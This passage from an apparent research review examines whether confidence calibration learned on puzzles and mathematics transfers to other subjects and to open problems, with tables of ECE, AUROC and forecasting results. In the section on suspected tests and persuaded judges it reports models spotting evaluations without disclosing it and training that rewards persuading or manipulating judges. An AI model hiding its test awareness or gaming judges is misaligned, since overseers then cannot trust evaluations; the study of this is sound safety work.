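After training only on trivia, the model separated the arithmetic problems it could solve from those it couldn't, and it did this better than with trivia questions. But the arithmetic set ranged from one-digit addition to three-digit multiplication, and mixing easy and hard problems inflates AUROC.

The general level of confidence transferred poorly and was mostly too low on the new tasks. On LAMBADA it was low for every question, and the Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 that would result from giving 50% confidence every time.

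The model trained only on trivia was mostly underconfident on GSM8K. Adding three more training tasks improved both scores but made the model overconfident, so someone who had seen only the trivia-trained version would have predicted the wrong direction of error. The added tasks included arithmetic problems written by a program, which made this a partial test of transfer from synthetic to natural questions. We can't tell what the arithmetic contributed, because the researchers added all three tasks at once.

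### From mathematics to trivia and science

Several studies from 2026 trained models' confidence on mathematics problems and tested it on other subjects. As with synthetic tasks, a program can check the answers to mathematics problems. But these studies used existing collections of problems rather than a generator with a difficulty setting, so they are only indirect evidence about transfer from synthetic tasks.

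Finlay and colleagues trained their models on 30,000 problems with numerical answers. They then tested the models on the expert-written science questions in GPQA and on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the much harder SimpleQA. The table shows the results for the larger model.

| Test questions | Accuracy after training | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
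| Mathematics | 81.7% | 0.137 | 0.022 | 0.609 | 0.797 |
| GPQA | 58.0% | 0.248 | 0.025 | 0.626 | 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | 57.0% | 0.298 | 0.111 | 0.597 | 0.857 |
| SimpleQA | 4.9% | 0.887 | 0.399 | 0.583 | 0.673 |

Calibration on GPQA was almost as good as on mathematics. The model was about as accurate on TriviaQA as on GPQA, but its ECE was more than four times as high on TriviaQA. Calibration learned on mathematics may therefore carry over better to other reasoning than to recalling facts. The smaller model's results don't clearly support this, since its ECE was 0.093 on GPQA and 0.082 on TriviaQA, although GPQA was also much harder for it.

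On SimpleQA, the training more than halved the error, but it remained very large. The model got only 5% of the questions right, and if it was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence fell from about 92% to 45%.

A good score on the training subject can be misleading, as one of the comparison methods used by Finlay and colleagues shows. The model trained with this method gave its confidence only before answering, and its ECE on mathematics was 0.023, almost the best of all the methods. Its accuracy on the four sets was 83%, 61%, 62% and 5%, and its ECE was 0.02, 0.19, 0.18 and 0.76. A model that always stated about 80% confidence would get almost exactly these errors. The model had learned its average success rate on mathematics and applied it to every question. A synthetic test with several difficulty levels would have revealed this.

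*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports larger failures. After RLCR, which rewards calibrated confidence as well as correct answers, the model was overconfident by 52.4 points on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, and by 29.1 points on LiveBench's reasoning problems. These gaps remained after calibration training on mathematics. The table shows average ECE over eight mathematics sets and eight other sets.

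| Version of the model | ECE on mathematics | ECE on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.344 | 0.469 |
| After RLCR | 0.145 | 0.312 |
| After supervised training, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.182 |

RLCR alone removed 58% of the error on mathematics but 34% on other subjects. Adding the supervised stage raised these figures to 75% and 61%. Factual questions again improved less than reasoning questions. With both stages, ECE was still 0.31 on NQ-Open, compared with 0.08 on the LiveBench problems. Part of the LiveBench improvement came from better answers, because accuracy there rose from 32% with RLCR alone to 42% with both stages.

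Transferred confidence can also be far too low. In *Confidence Before Answering*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on mathematics to state their confidence before answering. For the 3-billion-parameter model, ECE fell from 0.66 to 0.14 on factual questions but only from 0.30 to 0.28 on code. They also trained a probe on the activations of a 7-billion-parameter model, and the probe's ECE was 0.12 on mathematics and 0.71 on code. Because the model got 77% of the code problems right, the probe could have been overconfident by at most 23 points on average. To reach an ECE of 0.71, it must have been severely underconfident, with a mean confidence of roughly 6%.

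### Correction curves on new questions and new models

Fitting a correction curve is simpler than training, but the curve is just as closely tied to the questions it was fitted on. In the Llama 3.1 8B results described earlier, a curve fitted on GSM8K improved calibration on GSMHard, while a curve fitted on GSMHard worsened it on GSM8K. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* found the same asymmetry for Qwen3-4B with a flexible curve. The curve fitted on the easier set lowered ECE on the harder one by 0.034, while the curve fitted on the harder set raised ECE on the easier one by 0.242. Temperature scaling improved calibration slightly in both directions.

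Differences in accuracy can explain most of this asymmetry. Both models were overconfident on both sets. A curve fitted on easy questions lowers confidence slightly, which helps on hard questions but is too small a correction, while a curve fitted on hard questions lowers confidence too much for easy ones. An improvement on hard questions from a curve fitted on easy ones therefore doesn't show that the curve captured anything common to both sets beyond the model's overconfidence.

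Moving a correction between models can be much worse. When the researchers applied Qwen's temperature setting for GSM8K to Llama's answers on the same questions, Llama's ECE rose by 0.658, to about 0.82. Llama got 82% of these questions right, so its corrected confidence must have been close to zero. Temperature is the number that divides a model's raw scores. The best value was 3.9 for Qwen but 1.8 for Llama, so Qwen's setting flattened Llama's probabilities far too much.

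On GSMHard, the same kind of transfer lowered Llama's ECE from 0.62 to about 0.30. But Llama's accuracy there was 35%, so confidence close to zero would also have produced an ECE of about 0.35. The transfer probably made the same mistake here, on questions where it did less harm. None of these questions came from a synthetic test generator, but a curve fitted on puzzles could have the same problem.

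### Whether the ranking of models carries over

To compare two rankings of the same *n* models, researchers often use Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. It is 1 when the orders match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. A high correlation between puzzles and natural questions would help someone choose the better calibrated of two models. It wouldn't show that either model's confidence can be taken at face value.

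The study of confidence priors provides enough data for a small example, with mathematics in place of puzzles. It trained the same base model with five reinforcement learning methods and measured average ECE on mathematics and on other subjects.

| Training method | ECE on mathematics | Rank | ECE on other subjects | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCPO | 0.122 | 1 | 0.324 | 4 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 2 | 0.312 | 3 |
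| ReDoubt | 0.169 | 3 | 0.240 | 1 |
| CoCA | 0.200 | 4 | 0.241 | 2 |
| C3RL | 0.281 | 5 | 0.480 | 5 |

The squared differences add up to 18, so ρ = 1 − 108/120 = 0.1. The method with the best calibration on mathematics came fourth elsewhere. But ρ depends heavily on which models are included. Leaving out C3RL, which was worst on both, changes ρ to −0.8. Adding the study's other eight versions of the model instead, including the untrained one, raises it to about 0.64, because some of them are badly calibrated on everything. A correlation can therefore be high because a study includes a few very badly calibrated models, even if the test can't rank the good ones.

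Testing only a few models makes this worse. If two rankings are unrelated, ρ varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1/√(*n* − 1). This is 0.5 for five models and 0.32 for 11, the number that Michael and colleagues tested. Reducing it to 0.2 takes 26 models. Versions of one base model are also less informative than the same number of unrelated models, because the versions share most of what they have learned.

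Which of two models is better calibrated can depend on the task. Finlay and colleagues' smaller model was very slightly worse calibrated on mathematics than the version with swapped training targets, but better calibrated on SimpleQA, with an ECE of 0.296 compared with 0.529. In *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B was more overconfident than Olmo-3-7B on science questions (58.7 points compared with 49.3) but less overconfident when using software tools (32.4 points compared with 36.7).

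Even when the ranking of models carries over from synthetic tasks to natural questions, it may do so because some models are more accurate on every subject. The synthetic comparison should therefore use difficulty levels at which the models are equally accurate.

Experimenters can also test whether a single model's confidence falls with its accuracy across other subjects as it does across mathematics sets. The study of confidence priors calculated ordinary correlations between mean confidence and accuracy over eight mathematics sets and eight sets from other subjects. For RLCR, the correlation was 0.77 on mathematics and 0.51 elsewhere. For DCPO with the supervised stage, it was 0.996 on mathematics and 0.61 elsewhere. Tracking difficulty almost perfectly in the training subject therefore did not guarantee good tracking outside it, although eight sets is again a small number.

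### Different causes of error

Models make different kinds of mistakes on different tasks. An error in multiplying two long numbers can come from a slip in carrying out a familiar procedure, while a wrong answer to a trivia question usually comes from a missing or false fact. A model could learn from multiplication to detect signs of a slip, such as a step it nearly wrote differently, but a false fact learned in training may produce no such sign.

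The same readout can therefore mean different things on different tasks. Low agreement between repeated answers reveals random slips in multiplication, but a model that has learned the wrong birthplace for a composer may give the same wrong answer every time. Kadavath and colleagues found that more varied answers were a sign of error on trivia. On programming problems, they found that variation became a less useful sign as models grew larger, because the larger models often wrote several different working programs.

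Difficulty is also easier to see in many synthetic tasks than in natural questions. Training on puzzles that look alike but differ in difficulty should help, but it can't teach a model the chemistry it needs to recognise a hard chemistry question.

### The case for a shared signal of error

These differences would matter less if a model had an internal sign that it was likely to be wrong, whatever the cause. Training on puzzles could then teach the model to report this sign, and the skill would carry over to other subjects.

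The strongest evidence for this comes from Finlay and colleagues' larger model. Training on mathematics raised its AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.597 to 0.857, higher than its AUROC on mathematics. The training could hardly have taught it which trivia questions it would get wrong, so it probably learned to express uncertainty it could already detect. Li and colleagues found smaller gains on factual questions after mathematics training, with AUROC rising from 0.53 to 0.71, from 0.57 to 0.73 and from 0.63 to 0.69 for their three models.

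Kadavath and colleagues' model also adjusted its confidence sensibly when given information that its training hadn't included. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, it estimated an 18% chance that it would answer correctly. Its estimate rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. On GSM8K, correct hints raised its confidence more than wrong ones, and hints from unrelated problems lowered it. Learning only which trivia topics were hard would not explain these changes.

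Probes provide some evidence against a single signal that marks errors on every subject. The probe that Li and colleagues trained on mathematics had an AUROC of 0.84 there, but only 0.62 on code and 0.64 on factual questions. A probe might be expected to find such a signal if it existed. However, mathematics problems also contain their own signs of difficulty, and a probe that relies on those can do well in training without finding the general signal. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan's probes did transfer from program-written additions to word problems, but the steps they judged were still additions.

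It is also unclear whether a model's confidence reflects anything specific to that model. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict which exam questions Llama would get right. Llama's predictions were 77.6% accurate and Qwen's were 78.2%, so Llama seemed to have no private information about its own success. Kadavath and colleagues had found a small advantage for self-prediction in a similar comparison. On trivia questions that only one of two models could answer, that model was 5 to 7 points more confident than the other.

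Most of what transfers may therefore be a general sense of which questions are hard for language models. That would still be useful, but puzzles may not be a good way to learn it, because judging how hard a biology question is for a language model probably requires some knowledge of biology.

Xiao and colleagues also tested how well such predictions transfer by training a single predictor on the records of eight models. It worked well for models outside its training data. For one of these, Qwen3-32B, the predictor's ECE was 0.029, compared with 0.073 for the model's own token probabilities. Transfer to a new set of questions was harder. The predictor separated right answers from wrong better than one trained on the new set, but it matched that predictor's calibration only after the researchers adjusted it using 5% of the new set, or roughly 700 marked answers.

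Confidence trained only on puzzles is therefore likely to be more useful for deciding which answers to natural questions to check first than for estimating how many are right. An experimenter can correct the overall confidence level using a few hundred graded answers to natural questions, as long as the remaining questions are of the same kind and about as hard.

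## Judging a claim of calibration on questions humans cannot check

Any claim that a model is calibrated on uncheckable questions depends on an assumption that no test on other questions can confirm. For every confidence *p* that the model gives on the target questions, the assumption is that

P(correct | confidence = *p*, target questions) = P(correct | confidence = *p*, tested questions).

If the model was calibrated on the tested questions, the right-hand side equals *p*, so the model is also calibrated on the target questions. It can get far fewer of the target questions right, as long as it gives low confidence more often, but answers given with 90% confidence, for example, must be right equally often in both sets. The test also needs enough answers at each confidence level. If a model gave 5% confidence only twice on puzzles, those results provide almost no evidence about its 5% answers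 to open problems.

### How a model can pass at every level and fail on the target

Suppose a model's only mistakes on puzzles are slips in its working. It reports 90% confidence when its working looks sound and 40% when it notices a doubtful step, and these figures match how often it is right. Harder puzzles contain more doubtful steps, so it reports 40% confidence on more of them.

| Questions | Share of answers given at 90% | Right when confidence is 90% | Right when confidence is 40% | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
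|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy puzzles | 90% | 90% | 40% | 85% | 85% | 0 |
| Medium puzzles | 50% | 90% | 40% | 65% | 65% | 0 |
| Hard puzzles | 10% | 90% | 40% | 45% | 45% | 0 |
| Target questions | 50% | 60% | 27% | 65% | 43% | +22 points |

On the target questions, the model makes slips at the same rate as before. But for a third of these questions, its training text contains a widespread mistake that makes its answer wrong even when it makes no slips. The mistake doesn't make any step look doubtful, so the model's confidence stays the same. The answers it gives with 90% confidence are therefore right 0.9 × 2/3 = 60% of the time.

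Testing more difficulty levels of the same puzzles would not have revealed the problem, because every error on them is a slip. The model's confidence would still help somewhat in choosing which answers to trust, since its AUROC is 0.77 on the medium puzzles and 0.67 on the target questions.

Since nobody can check the answers to the target questions, the best way to judge the assumption that calibration carries over from the tested questions is to look for causes of error found only in the target questions.

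### Errors learned from human consensus

One such cause is a mistaken belief that experts share. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices in the obvious way takes about *n*³ operations. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest power of *n* that any method can get arbitrarily close to. It is at least 2, because the result has *n*² entries. Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that decades of work had brought the upper bound down to about 2.371 by 2024, and that many researchers expected the true value to be 2. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that it is exactly 9/4. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls colleagues expressing "extreme confidence" that ω was 2, although he knew of no strong argument for it.

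A model trained on what those researchers wrote would probably have shared their view. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that training text inevitably contains errors and half-truths. The first stage of training rewards a model for matching that text. If 95% of the passages that suggest a value for ω suggest 2, a model that matches them perfectly will assign 2 a probability of 95%. It would be calibrated to what people write, which is usually a good guide to the truth but wasn't in this case. Arithmetic tasks don't have this problem, because experts don't share a long-held false belief about the value of 483 × 607.

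The unit distance problem is a similar case. It asks how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to OpenAI, people widely believed for decades that no arrangement could do much better than a square grid, until its model disproved this in 2026. But consensus is often right. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how, in the same month as the result on ω, AI systems proved two long-standing conjectures, the generalised Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP (an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP).

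An experimenter could imitate a false consensus by inventing an operation on whole numbers. A few training documents would define it exactly, and many more would repeat a false rule about it. The experimenter would set the difficulty by changing the share of documents that repeat the false rule, and a program would compute the true results from the definition. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned "quirky" models to make systematic mistakes, which suggests that this is practical.

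Such a test would show whether a model becomes less confident when a claim is popular but poorly supported, but not how often experts are wrong about real open questions. In the example above, the 22-point gap comes entirely from the assumption that a third of the target questions involve a shared mistake. If a tenth of them did, the gap would be 6.5 points.

### Unsettled questions, suspected tests and persuaded judges

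Some target questions may have no settled answer, even in mathematics. When Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had a model list 100 open conjectures, five entries did not state the intended problem as a clear true-or-false question. A puzzle generator can imitate this by leaving out a premise or writing a rule that has two valid readings, and testers can then check whether the model notices. But the program's author decides which puzzles are defective, so no generator can include a question such as whether historians will ever agree on the causes of a war.

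A model might also treat puzzles as tests and behave differently in ordinary use. A request to multiply two eight-digit numbers and state a confidence percentage looks very much like a test. In pre-deployment testing, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Earlier AISI results, cited in IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, show that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The more recent GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of such awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to the OpenAI system card quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

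None of these findings shows that suspecting a test changes a model's confidence. An experimenter could check by presenting the same calculation as a bare puzzle and as part of a realistic job, such as checking an invoice, and comparing the calibration gaps. If the gaps differ, the puzzle results are a poor guide to ordinary use. Matching gaps wouldn't rule out an effect, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests even if its output doesn't mention it.

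Training can create another difference. Developers can reward correct answers when a program can mark them. On other questions, they often have to rely on a person or another model to judge, so training may reward answers that persuade the judge. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that current methods produce models that seek high scores and sometimes manipulate people to get them. In tests by Nie and colleagues, simple AI judges overrated answers from their own developer's models. A model could therefore learn well-calibrated confidence on arithmetic and inflated confidence on open-ended questions.

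To imitate this, an experimenter could train one copy of a model on puzzles marked by a program and another on the same puzzles marked by a weak judge that can't solve them. The true answers would show how much the judge's approval inflated the second copy's confidence. The experiment wouldn't show how much real training has inflated models' confidence on research questions, because that depends on the judges developers used and the mistakes those judges made.

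### What a failure or a pass is worth

Despite these limits, a synthetic test can refute a claim that a model is calibrated on all questions, because that claim covers puzzles too. One clear failure is enough, and showing it takes only a few hundred questions at one difficulty level. For example, a model that is 30 percentage points overconfident on eight-digit multiplication isn't generally calibrated. It could still be calibrated on open problems, but its developer would need separate evidence to show that.

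Passing a calibration test is weaker evidence than failing one, especially if the test covers only one kind of task. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that nearly all their models were accurate and well calibrated on mathematics. But on questions the models had no way to answer, the better models tended to state 25% confidence, the chance of guessing correctly from four options, although they were right far more often.

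Passing on many unrelated task families is stronger evidence of general calibration than passing on similar ones. Suppose a generally calibrated model would pass on a task family 95% of the time, and a model without general calibration would pass half the time. One pass then multiplies the odds of general calibration by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. Ten passes on unrelated families multiply them by 1.9¹⁰, or about 600. If all ten families are variants of long addition, the model will tend to pass or fail them together, so ten passes are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

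But even a model that passes ten unrelated tests may be calibrated only on questions whose answers a program can check. The ten passes are just as likely under that hypothesis as under general calibration, so they don't change the odds between the two. The hypothesis is also plausible, given how developers train models.

### The formal result on many domains

Some mathematics supports testing on many unlike tasks. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, consider a classifier that gives a group of patients in each of two hospitals a 90% chance of being ill. If 85% of the group are ill in one hospital and 95% in the other, the classifier may be relying on a cue that works differently in each, such as marks that technicians put on X-rays. They call such a cue spurious. They prove that a classifier that is calibrated in enough hospitals, or other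 domains, must ignore spurious cues, and will then be calibrated in new domains of the same kind. Their main theorem has these conditions:

- The classifier is linear, which means that it multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.
- For each of the two outcomes, the inputs follow a normal distribution. The distribution of the stable inputs is the same in every domain, while that of the spurious ones changes.
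- Both outcomes are equally common in every domain as in every other, so a hospital with twice as many ill patients would not qualify.
- The classifier is exactly calibrated in more than 2*d* domains, where *d* is the number of spurious inputs.
- The domains are in general position, which rules out special arrangements such as several copies of one domain. Almost any random choice satisfies this.

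The general setting also assumes that there are no hidden variables and that the domain has no direct effect on the outcome.

To apply the theorem to a synthetic test, an experimenter can treat each task family as a domain and the correctness of the model's answer as the outcome. Choosing suitable difficulty levels can keep accuracy the same across families. But a language model isn't linear, and nobody knows how many spurious cues its confidence depends on. If it depended on 50, the test would need more than 100 families, about as many as Reasoning Gym contains.

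The assumption about direct effects is a bigger problem. In the example with the widespread mistake, the model's working looks the same as on the puzzles, but its answers are wrong more often. The new domain itself has changed the chance of being right, which the theorem assumes can't happen. The result therefore supports using varied tasks to stop a model from relying on cues such as the length of the numbers, but it doesn't show that varied tasks protect against a new kind of error.

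A model that is calibrated on each of several task families is also calibrated on any mixture of them, because at confidence *p* the share of right answers is *p* in every part of the mixture. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) extends this idea to new domains that resemble a mixture of the tested ones. An open problem in geometry is unlikely to resemble a mixture of Sudoku and long multiplication, so calibration on those two tasks would not establish calibration on the geometry problem.

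### Scoring confidence once open problems are settled

A more direct check is to record a model's confidence on open problems and score it when someone settles them. The record should include the model version, the exact statement of the problem, the wording of the request and the date. It should also specify whether the confidence is the chance that a conjecture is true, that the model will solve it, or that a finished proof is valid.

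Many of the 2026 proofs come with Lean versions, which makes this practical. It's best to score only those. Maier reports that in October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts without Lean proofs after a sign error was found.

A few results can't show much about whether a model is calibrated. Suppose a model had given 95% confidence to each of three statements: the generalised Riemann hypothesis, VP ≠ VNP and ω = 2. It would have been wrong about the last one. But even a model that was well calibrated at 95% would have had a 14% chance of at least one miss, assuming the three were independent.

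Khaitan and colleagues collected many more forecasts. They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that studies shapes with differential equations, that it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. They recorded the probability it gave for solving each one on August 12, 2026, and the model worked on them until September 1. They then removed 13 problems, eight because someone had already solved them and five because their statements were faulty. The model solved nine of the remaining 87, with proofs checked in Lean.

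| Stated chance of solving | Problems | Mean stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |
| All | 87 | 61.7% | 10.3% |

The model's stated probabilities implied that it would solve about 54 problems, but it solved nine, so it was overconfident by 51 percentage points. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always stating 50%. Its probabilities were better at ranking the problems than at predicting how many it would solve. They had an AUROC of 0.714, although the standard error is about 0.1 because there were only nine successes. Some of those successes were also related, since one argument settled two linked problems and another settled three.

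The model chose the problems itself, but that doesn't explain the gap. A calibrated model will solve about 70% of the problems to which it gives a 70% chance, however many low-confidence problems it leaves out. Because of that choice, though, the study provides no evidence about calibration below 50% confidence. It also measured the model's confidence before each attempt, not its confidence in a finished proof. Two of the model's 11 answers to problems that were open in August took advantage of conditions omitted from the written statements, so the proofs were valid but didn't solve the intended problems. Khaitan and colleagues didn't test the model on puzzles, so nobody knows whether a synthetic test would have predicted the gap of 51 points. Future studies of this kind could run such a test on the same version of the model with little extra effort.

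### Collections of unsolved questions

Several collections supply problems for such a study. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) contains 1,642 open problems stated in Lean and 2,923 solved ones that an experimenter could use for comparison. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) introduces HorizonMath, a set of 113 mostly unsolved problems with programs that check proposed answers. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 of 652 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős for their interest and difficulty. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them.

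Experimenters can sometimes use problems solved after a model's knowledge cutoff instead of waiting for new solutions. The research organisation Epoch AI lists 17 of the Erdős problems as solved since the benchmark's release. All the solutions came after June 2026, the latest knowledge cutoff of any model Epoch AI had tested by the end of October. An experimenter can therefore turn off web search, ask those models how likely each conjecture is to be true, and score the replies immediately.

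Checking remains a weak point outside formal mathematics. Nie and colleagues' automated checkers accepted answers to 144 of their 500 unsolved questions. People reviewed 91 of these and found only ten correct, or 11%. Many of the wrong answers cited references that don't exist, which the checkers had missed. On the exam with known answers, 31% and 40% of the answers accepted by the two most precise checkers were correct. Those rates would have been far too optimistic as estimates for the unsolved questions. Some of the drop would occur even if a checker worked equally well on both sets, because fewer answers to the unsolved questions were right in the first place.

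Faulty problems can also distort the results. *FrontierMath Erdős* notes that another collection, FrontierMath: Open Problems, removed two problems in July 2026 because their checking programs didn't recognise correct solutions reliably enough. That collection's creators estimate that 10–40% of its problems are unsolvable, as the larger River Crossing puzzles are.

### Why the first problems to be settled are not typical

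The problems that people or models settle first are unlikely to be a fair sample of all open problems. Suppose a model puts 80% on each of 100 conjectures, and 80 of them are true, so it is perfectly calibrated. Disproving a false conjecture may take just one counterexample, which can be easier to find than a proof. If researchers settle half of the 20 false conjectures within a year but only a tenth of the 80 true ones, they will disprove ten and prove eight. Only 44% of the settled conjectures are true, so the model looks overconfident by 36 percentage points.

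The bias could also go the other way, for instance if researchers mostly settle conjectures that everybody already finds convincing. With 82 of the 100 conjectures still open, the settled ones show only that between 8% and 90% of the 100 are true. Reports should therefore give the number of unsettled conjectures beside any calibration score.

Asking whether the model will solve each problem by a fixed date avoids this bias, because every problem has an outcome on that date. But the researchers have to publish the full list of problems in advance. *OEIS Open* (2026) points out that reports of AI solving open problems often don't disclose which other problems the AI tried, so nobody can calculate a success rate. Solutions can also enter the training data of later models, and a model that has already read the proof is no longer forecasting.

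### Consistency between related answers

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) proposed comparing a model's answers to related questions when people can't tell whether the individual answers are right. For example, a model that assigns a probability of 70% to a conjecture and 50% to its negation has made a mistake, whether or not the conjecture is true.

Averaged over many questions, such mistakes put a lower limit on miscalibration. Suppose a model's mean probability is 0.65 for a set of statements and 0.50 for their negations. Exactly one of each pair is true, so the true frequencies add up to 1, while the means add up to 1.15. The calibration gaps on the two sets must therefore add up to 0.15, so at least one is 0.075 or more. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) develops stronger limits of this kind. In a study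 of four models on two datasets, all seven of the planned tests that went ahead proved some miscalibration, with lower limits from 0.029 to 0.194.

A contradiction on a single question doesn't prove that a model is miscalibrated. Suppose a model assigns each statement a probability of either 0% or 100% and is always right, but assigns each statement's negation 50%. If half the statements are true, both sets of answers are calibrated, even though the two probabilities never add up to 100%.

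Consistent answers don't prove that a model is calibrated. A model that put 95% on ω = 2 and 5% on ω > 2 would have been perfectly consistent. Consistency may also become less informative if developers train for it, because a model can learn to make its probabilities add up without learning anything about which statements are true. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train for consistency, though they cite evidence that this can also make models agree more with whatever the user believes.

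### A checklist for reading a published claim

1. Which event does the confidence refer to, and did the researchers ask for it before or after the attempt?
2. Which model version, reasoning settings and tools did they use, and do these match the intended use?
3. Do they report the calibration gap and discrimination at each level, with the number of questions and unfinished attempts, or only a pooled score?
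4. Did the model fail often on some of the tested levels? Calibration where it is nearly always right says little about harder questions.
5. Does the model's confidence beat a constant guess and a formula based on visible features such as length?
6. If the claim extends beyond the checked levels, did the researchers write down a forecast before seeing the marks, and how far did it hold? Curves that agree on checked levels can diverge further out.
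7. How many task families did they test, and do the causes of error differ between them? Do the tests include natural questions on subjects that the model's confidence training left out?
8. What could make the model wrong on the target questions that could not make it wrong on the tests? A false consensus and a persuadable judge are two candidates.
9. If the evidence includes open problems, who chose them, how many remain unsettled, and could the model have read the solutions?
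10. Does the claim concern the ranking of answers or the percentages themselves? A model can be useful for deciding which proof to check first even if its 60% means 10%.
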